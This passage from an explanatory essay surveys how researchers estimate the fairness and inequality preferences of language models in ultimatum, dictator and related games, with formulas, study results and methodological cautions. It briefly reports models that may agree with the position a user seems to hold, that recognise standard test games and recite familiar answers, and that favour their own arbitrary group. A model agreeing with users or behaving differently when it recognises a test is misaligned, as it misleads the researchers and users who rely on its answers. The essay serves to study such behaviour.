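| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 |

The estimate of $\alpha$ grows very quickly as the threshold approaches half, so Mistral's figure is less extraordinary than it looks. A minimum of 44 per cent would imply an $\alpha$ of 3.7, and one of 49 per cent would imply 24.5.

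Researchers commonly cite an average $\alpha$ of 0.6 to 1.0 for people, but a few people who insist on nearly half can pull the average well above the typical value. People reject offers below 20 per cent only about half the time, which suggests that a typical person's $\alpha$ is around one third or a little lower. A model with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 would therefore look unusually tolerant of inequality next to the human average, even though it would reject offers that many people accept.

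### Gifts the formula rules out

In a dictator game, the formula allows very little variety. A dictator who keeps a share $k$ of at least half is ahead by $2k-1$, so the utility is

$$k - \beta(2k-1) = \beta + (1-2\beta)k$$

If $\beta$ is below one half, utility rises with every cent the dictator keeps, so the best choice is to give nothing. If $\beta$ is above one half, keeping more than an equal share lowers utility, so the best choice is to give half. A dictator would give an amount in between, such as a third, only if $\beta$ were exactly one half, and giving nothing would then yield the same utility.

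The formula can't easily explain the 47 per cent of people in Engel's meta-study who gave an amount other than nothing or half. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), an analysis of why people reject ultimatum offers, notes the same restriction and avoids it by assuming that extra money matters less to someone who already has more, which makes gifts between nothing and half possible.

That change doesn't help the formula explain hyper-fair offers. A dictator who gives away more than half has less money than under an equal split and less than the other player, and the formula counts both as losses. It predicts such a gift only if $\alpha$ is below −0.5, which describes someone who enjoys having less than the other player. Fear of rejection doesn't explain these offers in ultimatum games either, because a responder with a positive $\alpha$ always accepts half. Llama 3.2 offered an average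 of 68 per cent, more than the usual inequality-averse player would ever offer.

The formula also depends only on payoffs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave half of its 30 cents to a speaker with an egalitarian opinion and nothing to one who relied on statistics. To fit both choices, $\beta$ would have to be above one half for the first recipient and below one half for the second.

### Published estimates for models

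*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) fitted the formula to models that are now several generations old. Each model played the ultimatum game in both roles. The researchers first checked that it could calculate what each player would receive, and six of nine models passed, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Most had a lower $\alpha$ and a higher $\beta$ than people, so they accepted worse offers and made better ones.

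One of the six, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer. Ross and colleagues describe its $\alpha$ as extremely large, but if it also rejected equal splits, no value of $\alpha$ can explain its behaviour, because even a very large $\alpha$ only brings the threshold for accepting an offer close to half.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives exact figures for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model divided pots of 2 to 10 units in whole numbers, with 100 repetitions of each configuration.

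| Who | Date of study | Game | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, as cited by Corazzini and colleagues | 1999 | Several | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Models tested by Ross and colleagues | 2024 | Ultimatum | Mostly lower than people's | Higher than people's |
| Gemma-7B | 2025 | Ultimatum | 0.454 | 0.542 |

Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer, but its $\alpha$ of 0.454 implies that it would reject offers below 24 per cent of the pot. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an $\alpha$ of at most 0.125. The small pots may explain the discrepancy. In a pot of 3, the smallest positive offer is a third of the total, and accepting it is compatible with any $\alpha$ up to 1. Averaging over such pots would make the model look stricter than it was.

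The value of $\beta$ is also uncertain, because the researchers estimated it from ultimatum offers, which may reflect the risk of rejection. Even if that risk had no effect, an offer of half shows only that $\beta$ is at least one half, so it can't distinguish 0.542 from 0.9. Gemma readily accepted low offers, so it is plausible that it is more averse to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern, but the exact estimates deserve little weight.

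In a dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split, so fear of rejection does not affect the choice. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, used dictator-style games to study open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most favoured equal splits, and the researchers concluded that the models were more averse to inequality than people usually are. They used a random-utility model, in which a player is more likely to choose an option with a higher utility but sometimes chooses another, so an unusual answer can be treated as noise rather than as a different preference.

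Equal splits of a fixed sum can't show how far $\beta$ exceeds one half. The estimate has to come from how rarely a model departs from an equal split, and a model that simply repeats a familiar answer will also rarely depart from it. Cook and colleagues found signs of familiarity with the economic literature on such games in the models' written reasoning. They write that a model that recognises the game may behave "more like an economics student than a simulated agent". These games also provide little evidence about $\alpha$, because the dictator is behind only after giving away more than half.

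Experimenters can measure $\beta$ more precisely by making equality cost something. Suppose a dictator chooses between keeping $20 while the other player gets nothing, and an equal payment of $x$ to both. The unequal option has a utility of $20 - 20\beta$, so a dictator who is indifferent at $x$ has

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{x}{20}$$

Someone who switches to equality once it pays $12 each has a $\beta$ of 0.4, while someone who switches at $4 each has a $\beta$ of 0.8. A model that would give up $10 for equality but not $12 and a model that would give up $16 would both always split $20 equally, but this series of choices would distinguish them.

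### Adding the total and the worst-off

A player who gives up money to help someone poorer may want to raise the lowest payoff or the total, without minding inequality itself. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula in 2002 that allows for both motives. In its basic form, player $i$ values an outcome at

$$V_i = (1-\lambda)x_i + \lambda\bigl[\delta\min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)(x_1+\dots+x_n)\bigr]$$

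The weight $\lambda$ measures how much the player cares about the group as well as their own payoff. The weight $\delta$ divides that concern between the worst-off member's payoff and the group's total payoff. If $\lambda$ is 1, the player is impartial, and raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 moves them from maximizing total money (the utilitarian principle) to maximizing the lowest payoff (maximin).

This formula and Fehr and Schmidt's imply different choices when one player can gain at no cost to the other. Suppose a dictator can give both players $4, or take $4 and give the other player $7.50. On Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with a positive $\alpha$ prefers $4 each, a small case of levelling down, because the alternative leaves them with less than the other player. On Charness and Rabin's, a dictator with some concern for the total prefers the second option, since the lowest payoff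 is the same and the total is higher.

Each formula also fails to predict some behaviour that the other predicts. The basic Charness–Rabin formula never predicts that a player will reject a positive ultimatum offer, because neither self-interest nor the utilitarian or maximin standard favours doing so. The full version can predict a rejection, because it lets a player care less about someone who has behaved badly. In an ordinary dictator game, the basic formula also predicts a gift of nothing or half, because it too is linear in money.

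Charness and Rabin tested their ideas with dictator games in which people chose between two allocations, labelled left and right. The economist John Horton gave these games to models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which now includes results for newer models. He first asked each model to choose without further instructions. He then assigned it a persona that cared only about fairness between the players, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff.

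The models mostly chose as their persona required, except in a game where the more equal option was also the spiteful one. In that game, DeepSeek and Llama 3 70B failed to choose equality even when told to care about nothing else. Perhaps, like many egalitarians, they didn't take "fairness" to mean a smaller gap whatever the consequences. The experiment showed that models can follow a stated preference in simple choices, but not how averse to inequality they are when they aren't assigned a preference.

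In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used such personas to imitate a population. They gave GPT-4o many short descriptions of a person, then found the mixture whose answers best matched human data. In Charness and Rabin's games, GPT-4o without a persona seems to have chosen the option on the same side almost every time, while a fitted mixture of preference types came closer to people's choices. Since the payoffs on each side change from game to game, GPT-4o may have responded more to an option's position than to its payoffs.

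A mixture can fit the data well without capturing people's motives. Manning and Horton give the example of a model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. It might reproduce human offers in a $20 dictator game, but it couldn't follow the instruction with only $5 to divide. Telling the model that it is self-interested but fair could work in both games. Manning and Horton therefore test each mixture on a different game from the one used to fit it.

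Even a mixture that passes this test describes the people whose data the researchers matched, so a best fit with 40 per cent selfish agents doesn't mean that GPT-4o is 40 per cent selfish.

### Finding an exponent

For impartial spectators, researchers can use the simpler power mean, which has a single exponent $p$. An extra dollar for someone with $10,000 counts $4^{1-p}$ times as much as one for someone with $40,000. The two dollars count equally when $p$ is 1, but the poorer person's counts 4 times as much when $p$ is 0, 16 times when it is −1 and 256 times when it is −3.

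A single choice from the A to D menu places a spectator's exponent within a range.

| Choice | Exponents that lead to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C (2, 20, 50) | Above 0.71 | $p = 1$, the ordinary average |
| B (8, 22, 36) | −0.73 to 0.71 | $p = 0$, the geometric mean |
| D (10, 20, 24) | −2.95 to −0.73 | $p = -1$ |
| A (12, 14, 16) | Below −2.95 | Strongly negative, close to maximin |

Further questions can narrow the range. If a model chose B, the experimenter could then ask whether two people should have incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 or $20,000 each. The geometric mean is $20,000 in both cases, so a spectator with an exponent of 0 is indifferent. The exponent is below 0 if the model chooses the equal incomes and above 0 if it chooses the unequal ones. The next question can split the remaining range again.

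Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, turned this idea into an algorithm and proved that the number of questions it needs grows only logarithmically with the precision required. They applied it to losses, for which the exponents run the other way. With losses $s_g$ to several groups and known weights $w_g$, the quantity to minimise is

$$M_p = \Bigl(\sum_g w_g s_g^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

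When the exponent $p$ is 1, only the weighted total of the losses matters. As $p$ rises towards infinity, the largest loss comes to determine the choice. For two groups of equal weight, a chooser with an exponent above about 1.9 would prefer both groups losing 7 to one losing 10 and the other nothing, even though the equal losses add up to 14. Below that threshold, the preference reverses.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout at temperature 0. The search usually needed no more than 10 questions and never more than 25. The result depended on the exponent at which the search started. In a scenario about disaster relief, all four models appeared roughly utilitarian when the search started at 1, but tended to appear more egalitarian when it started at infinity. Llama 4 favoured equality more than Llama 3.3 and Gemma did.

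Becquey and colleagues suspect that the early questions anchor the models' later answers, perhaps because models tend to agree with the position the user seems to hold. They suggest mixing in random dilemmas to prevent this. A precise exponent is misleading if a different starting point would have produced a different one. The search treats each answer as correct and narrows the range accordingly, so it would return a precise-looking exponent even for a model that answered at random.

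### Whether there is a utility function to estimate

Economists can check for random or contradictory answers before estimating a model's inequality aversion. Suppose a model gives away $4 when it could have given $6, and later gives $6 when it could have given $4. Unless it is indifferent between the two, no fixed utility function explains both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this idea to longer chains of choices. A set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced them all.

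Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the test to 39 models. The choices concerned five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to restrict individual freedom for the general welfare. In each of 161 rounds, the model picked one of 100 combinations of answers, among which agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with others. Because the menus left out many possible answers, even a consistent chooser might sometimes have violated GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency with that of randomly generated choices from the same menus.

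Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 per cent of the random sets. The seven included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, all now old. About two models would pass by chance, so some probably have fairly stable moral preferences. For the other 32, the test gives no good reason to assume a utility function.

These results may not apply to choices about money. Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which models divided budgets between options, including payments to themselves and to others. The models were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people. Dividing a budget is a more familiar task than choosing among 100 sets of moral opinions, and a model can pass the consistency test by following a simple rule.

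A dictator who always spends half the budget on the other player, whatever the price of giving, satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Someone who maximises the product of the two payoffs would make the same choices. A researcher can therefore estimate a utility function from choices that satisfy GARP, but those choices don't establish that the model weighed the payoffs.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

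Fitting a utility function is also harder when a game has several rounds, because a player who contributes little to a shared project may be selfish, may not have thought about later rounds, or may just have repeated the previous move. An analyst who assumes perfect play will attribute the low contribution to selfishness in all three cases.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated preferences and these other tendencies together. It studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources, each lasting one to five rounds. In the simplest game, each token a player contributed returned less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players combined. The other player was a script that followed a rule stated in the prompt. The models also did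 a separate set of 15 choice tasks, many of which economists and psychologists developed for people.

The utility function included effects on the environment. Leaving those aside, it values a payoff of $X$ for the model and $Y$ for the other player at

$$U = (1-a)X + aY - e\,|X-Y|$$

where $a$ is the weight on the other player's payoff and $e$ is the weight on the gap between the two. Rearranging the terms gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with $\alpha = e - a$ and $\beta = e + a$. This makes it possible to translate the results for models without a persona.

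| | Weight on the other's payoff ($a$) | Weight on the gap ($e$) | Implied $\alpha$ | Implied $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice tasks | About 0.5 | Near 0 | About −0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Games | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

In the choice tasks, the models weighted both payoffs about equally and favoured a higher total. In the games, they put almost all the weight on their own payoff. There was little evidence of aversion to inequality itself in either setting.

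This seems to contradict Cook and colleagues, who found unusually strong inequality aversion. Differences in both the models and the tasks may help explain why. With an $\alpha$ of −0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, a player's utility is half the total payoff. Every division of a fixed $10 is then equally good, so the player loses nothing by choosing an equal split. An analyst who saw only those splits could mistake a way of breaking ties for a strong dislike of inequality. Tasks in which an equal split lowers the total payoff are better evidence of how much a model values equality.

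The low weight on the gap is unlikely to mean that the method can't detect inequality aversion. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about reducing inequality, a target weight of 1, the average estimate was 0.98 in the games and almost exactly 1 in the choice tasks. The method recovered moderate preferences less accurately. For personas meant to favour inequality with a weight of 0.5, the average estimate was 0.27 in the games and 0.34 in the choice tasks.

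The formula can't represent someone who minds being behind more than being ahead, because $a$ can't be negative and so $\beta$ can never be smaller than $\alpha$. People usually do mind being behind more, and the estimate for a model with the same pattern would be distorted.

Poor planning can't fully explain why the models were more selfish in the games. Even in final rounds, when there is nothing left to plan for, all three models earned more for themselves in every game than their choice-task answers predicted. Estimates from one game were a better guide to behaviour in another than the choice-task answers were. Using a model's preferences and habits estimated from one game, the researchers could usually predict its moves in a new game at least as accurately as if they had known its persona and assumed perfect play.

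Researchers who want to know how a model will share money in a negotiation should therefore observe it negotiating, since its answers to standard choice tasks may make it look more generous than it is. But the models may also have given less weight to the other player's payoff in the games because that player was known to follow a fixed rule. Running the choice tasks with the same scripted player as the recipient would show how much of the apparent selfishness came from the game and how much from who received the money.

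## How wording, stakes and training change the answers

The models that Abels and colleagues tested looked generous in standard choice tasks but selfish in games, so estimates of a model's preferences depend partly on how researchers measure them. A model might split money equally because its training data described these experiments, because its developers trained it to sound fair, because of a phrase in the prompt, or because the money is imaginary.

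### Recalling the published result

A model that offers 40 or 50 per cent in an ultimatum game may be repeating published results. Asking it whether it recognises the experiment is a weak test of this, because it may have learned a paper's result without being able to name the paper. *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, gave 19 models short descriptions drawn from 68 economics and finance papers and asked them to identify the source. Closed models correctly gave the title, an author and the journal 22.7 per cent of the time on average, and open models 0.6 per cent. Models' ability to name a paper was not consistently related to whether they got its finding right.

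A better test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points by giving the responder a fixed 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder that only wants points should reject anything below 40, but one that relies on the known human pattern of rejecting offers below about a third of the total would accept 33 or 37. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two. Seven of nine models never made an offer in that range, so Bin Tareaf presented all twelve models with a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50.

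Only the small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason before answering, set its acceptance threshold to match the new payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Of the other eleven models, two raised their threshold, two lowered it, three left it unchanged, three had no clear threshold, and one gained a threshold at 30. Not all of these failures suggest that the models were recalling published experiments. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40, which people in those experiments do not do.

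Bin Tareaf's clearest case of recall is Qwen3-32B, which acquired a threshold of 30. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, and in the altered one it accepted offers of 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. But mild inequality aversion could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, as in the ordinary game, and the responder has $\alpha$ = 0 and $\beta$ = 0.2. Rejecting is then worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 to the responder, who turns down 30 and accepts 33. Raising the payment for a rejection to 60 would distinguish the two explanations, because a remembered threshold would stay near 30 while this responder's would rise to 48.

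Some models' play in the prisoner's dilemma suggests recall and is harder to explain by preferences. People who play the game repeatedly often stop cooperating in the last round, when they no longer have a future relationship to protect. Three of ten models also defected in the last round when the payoffs gave them no reason to.

Developers could also deliberately train a model to recognise the standard games and play them fairly. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest testing models on payoffs and settings drawn from a very large set, so that no developer can prepare for all of them. They also consider fair play suspicious if it doesn't change with the payoffs.

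### Training a model towards chosen preferences

Outsiders rarely know the details of a developer's post-training, the stage that follows learning from text, but they can add some of their own and see what changes. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be moral. They defined both types with one formula:

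$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here $\pi(x,\hat{y})$ is the player's expected payoff from strategy $x$ if the other player behaves as expected, and $\pi(x,x)$ is the payoff if the other player uses the same strategy. The second term represents Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow. The self-interested type has a $\kappa$ of 0 and the moral type a $\kappa$ of 0.5.

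Each copy learned from 400 synthetic examples, all of them prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one example, both players earn 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 90 and a lone cooperator 34. A self-interested second player always defects, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. The first player expects the other to cooperate 28 per cent of the time after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. Cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 and defecting is worth 43.72, so even a self-interested first player should cooperate. The training text showed this calculation and ended with the best strategy.

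Lu and colleagues then tested each copy 50 times on 18 scenarios. These included trust games, in which one player invests money that grows and the other decides whether to return some, and ultimatum games in which the proposer could offer only an equal or a fixed unequal split. The human figures come from a 2024 study of 112 participants.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
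|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but carried over badly to the ultimatum game. A self-interested responder should accept every unequal offer in these scenarios, because rejecting always earned less, yet the self-interested copy rejected 44 per cent of them. When accepting gave it 15 points and rejecting gave it 10, it rejected every time. Those rejections alone could suggest that the model was giving up points to enforce fairness. The moral copy rejected about half of the offers, although Lu and colleagues write that a Kantian player accepts any offer.

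The researchers also fitted a utility function with parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$. GPT-4o's $\beta$ was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Training reduced it to 0.22 in the self-interested copy and 0.44 in the moral one, though the target was 0 for both. The moral copy's $\kappa$ rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to its target of 0.5, but the self-interested copy's also rose, to 0.17. These estimates are not very stable. Lu and colleagues put the original model's $\alpha$ at 0.04, well below the human estimate of 0.16. Chen and colleagues, in their summary of the same project, put it at 0.18 and call it close to human levels.

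Describing the two types in the prompt changed GPT-4o's choices less than training did. The model still cooperated at high rates, and the payoffs had little effect on its choices. A few hundred training examples can therefore change a model's choices in ways that a simple instruction does not. The experiment doesn't show that companies' own post-training makes their models split money equally. With no extra training, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated on the same tasks, so OpenAI's training doesn't generally produce GPT-4o's high rate of cooperation.

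### Same payoffs, different words

The language of the prompt affected how often groups of agents agreed on a principle, and GPT-4o picked equal divisions from a menu but hardly ever proposed them. Smaller changes to the prompt can matter too. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) described each of seven tasks in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions, then compared its results on a new description with those of a rule fitted directly to that description. Their measure of the difference is 0 if the results are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

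The average difference was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but 0.480 for ultimatum games and 0.525 for dictator games. A researcher can therefore learn something fairly general about a model's attitude to lotteries from one description, but much less about its generosity. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average over all seven tasks from 0.373 to 0.326, but it increased the difference in the ultimatum game by about a fifth, perhaps because the models reasoned about the story as well as the payoffs.

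These numbers make wording look more important in practice than it is. The measure records how often predictions differ but not by how much, so if one rule predicts a gift of $50, rules that predict $45 and $5 may count as equally far from it. When the researchers predicted choices from the description as well as the payoffs, they explained on average another 7.6 percentage points of the variation, or 3.4 points with step-by-step reasoning.

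Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. But changes in presentation alone had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in substance, such as a selfish persona or a moralised description. It makes sense for a model to respond to a selfish persona, but not to the order of the options.

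### Inside a model that gives

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied what a single word in the prompt changes inside Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model divide $100 as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". On average, it gave away 49.1 per cent when described as generous and 22.1 per cent when described as selfish. With neither adjective, it gave 46.4 per cent.

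As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. The researchers subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one and looked for features that aligned with the difference. They kept only features that did so consistently across nine pairs of prompts, which varied the sums and used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". From these they took the strongest 2,048, or 0.024 per cent of all the features.

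To test whether the features affected giving, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and replaced the features' values with those recorded under the opposite prompt. Most of the effect came from a group of 328 features that were relatively more active on reasoning problems than on more intuitive tasks, such as judging sentiment. Under the generous prompt, setting these features to their values from the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Doing the same with a similar number of features associated with the intuitive tasks reduced giving by 1 point.

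The researchers then combined the two groups into a single adjustment and added it to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. The adjustment moved gifts towards half when applied in one direction and towards nothing when applied in the other. It also worked in public goods, trust and ultimatum games. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent in the generous direction and fell to 2.8 per cent in the selfish one. The adjustment hardly affected the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which served as a placebo test.

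This is good evidence that the games share some internal mechanisms, but "altruism" may be the wrong name for them. In the ultimatum game, adjusting the model to be more generous raised both its offers and the lowest offer it would accept. Altruism doesn't obviously explain why it would demand more from the other player, but a preference for equal splits would explain both changes. The features that Zhang and colleagues associate with fairness also make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely.

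A tendency to write larger numbers could also explain these results, because the model answered every game with a single number, and a larger number counted as more generous or more insistent on fairness. The puzzles only partly rule this out, since they have well-known answers that may be hard to shift. Asking the model how much it would *keep* would be a better test, because a model that has become more generous should then give a smaller number.

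### When giving costs nothing

Even a consistent answer may not mean much if the model gives up nothing by choosing it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) divided model agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square, and asked each agent to split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agent could keep none of the points in one version of the experiment and as many as it liked in the other.

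| Model | Extra points for own group, costless | Extra points for own group, costly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Among the twelve OpenAI models that showed a substantial effect of group names in the costless version, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when allocation had a cost. These figures compare splits with and without visible group names, before the agents had any history together. Chen concludes that the favouritism reported in earlier studies results largely from costless allocation.

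Part of the fall in favouritism is arithmetic. In the costly version, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. An agent that keeps seven has only three to give, so it can favour its own group by three points at most. Comparing the share of the given points that went to each group would be fairer. But arithmetic can't explain everything, because deleting the words "you receive nothing either way" from the costless prompt cut the proportion of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, even though the agents still had all ten points to give.

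The behaviour agents had seen from others mattered more. After ten rounds of play, most models in the costly version strongly favoured their own group if its members had favoured one another. When Chen scripted a history in which an agent's own group favoured the other side, every model favoured the other side too. This is also evidence against simple recall, because a model repeating the psychology literature on arbitrary groups would favour its own. The history also made nearly all models more generous, and they now kept at most 2.8 points. An agent's generosity in a single dictator game may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour after watching others share or hoard.

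Chen's result is less of a problem for dictator and ultimatum games, because their players can already keep points, which makes these games similar to the costly version. Impartial spectators face the costless version, so a label that identifies a recipient's group, nationality or past behaviour may have an exaggerated effect on their decisions. Letting spectators keep some of the money would turn the task into a dictator game. It would be better to make the recipients bear the cost, as in the experiment with two workers, where moving money to the loser destroyed half of it.

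The points in Chen's costly version were also imaginary, so the experiment shows that models respond to a stated trade-off, not that they care about money. Raising the imaginary amount often has less effect. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o made similar choices whether a point was worth $0.50, $50 or $5,000, though larger sums changed the offers of most models Araujo and Uhlig tested.

### A hundred answers and a hundred people

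Repeated answers from one model don't come from different people, so the result of a statistical test on them applies only to that model and that prompt. If a model gives away half of its money in 98 out of 100 dictator games, a small p-value for the difference from the human average is correct, but the model might answer differently if the prompt were reworded.

The error in an average depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. If a study uses $M$ models, $W$ wordings for each and $R$ repetitions of each wording, and wants to describe models in general, the standard error is roughly

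$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{MW}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{MWR}}$$

The three $\sigma$'s are the standard deviations between models, between wordings and between repetitions. Suppose they are 15, 10 and 5 percentage points.

| How 100 answers are collected | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 wording, 100 repetitions | 18.0 points |
| 1 model, 10 wordings, 10 repetitions | 15.3 points |
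| 10 models, 10 wordings, 1 repetition | 4.9 points |

The usual calculation for the first design, which treats the answers like those of 100 people, gives 0.5 points. That figure is right for somebody who plans to use that exact model and prompt, but it is far too small for anyone else, and more repetitions barely help. Even the last figure is optimistic, because real models are not a random sample, and many share a developer, training text or an ancestor model.

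In Bin Tareaf's results, average offers in the ultimatum game differed widely between the twelve models, but three models offered exactly half on average, with no variation between runs to two decimal places. When answers vary so little between runs, even a trivial difference between two models is almost always statistically significant.

A narrow spread in a model's answers can also inflate effect sizes. Suppose people give 28 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and a model gives 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The difference is 0.8 human standard deviations. Cohen's $d$ usually combines the two spreads, which raises the figure to 1.1 only because the model's answers vary so little.

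Chen handles the problem better than most. Agents in the same group influence each other, so Chen treats each group as a single observation, which leaves only four to eight observations per condition from 3.3 million model calls. For claims about models in general, Chen counts each model once, but all fifteen models in that calculation come from OpenAI, so it can't establish much about other companies' models.

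A reader can check most of these points in any study of this kind:

- Look for a version of the game in which the well-known answer is wrong. If a model splits equally whatever the payoffs, the study has found a habit and not necessarily a view about fairness.
- See whether the researchers swapped the order of the options and tried several wordings, and whether they report each result separately. An average over wordings can hide answers that contradict each other.
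- Find out what an equal or generous choice cost, and who paid. If it cost nobody anything, it can't show how much the model values equality.
- Check whether a bias towards larger numbers, or towards the first option, would look like generosity.
- If the study credits a behaviour to training, look for the same model before and after that training.
- Count the models and developers before the answers. Ten thousand answers from one model are still evidence about one model.
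- Look at the full distribution of answers as well as the average, and note the model version, temperature and system prompt. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later study that disagrees has tested the same thing.
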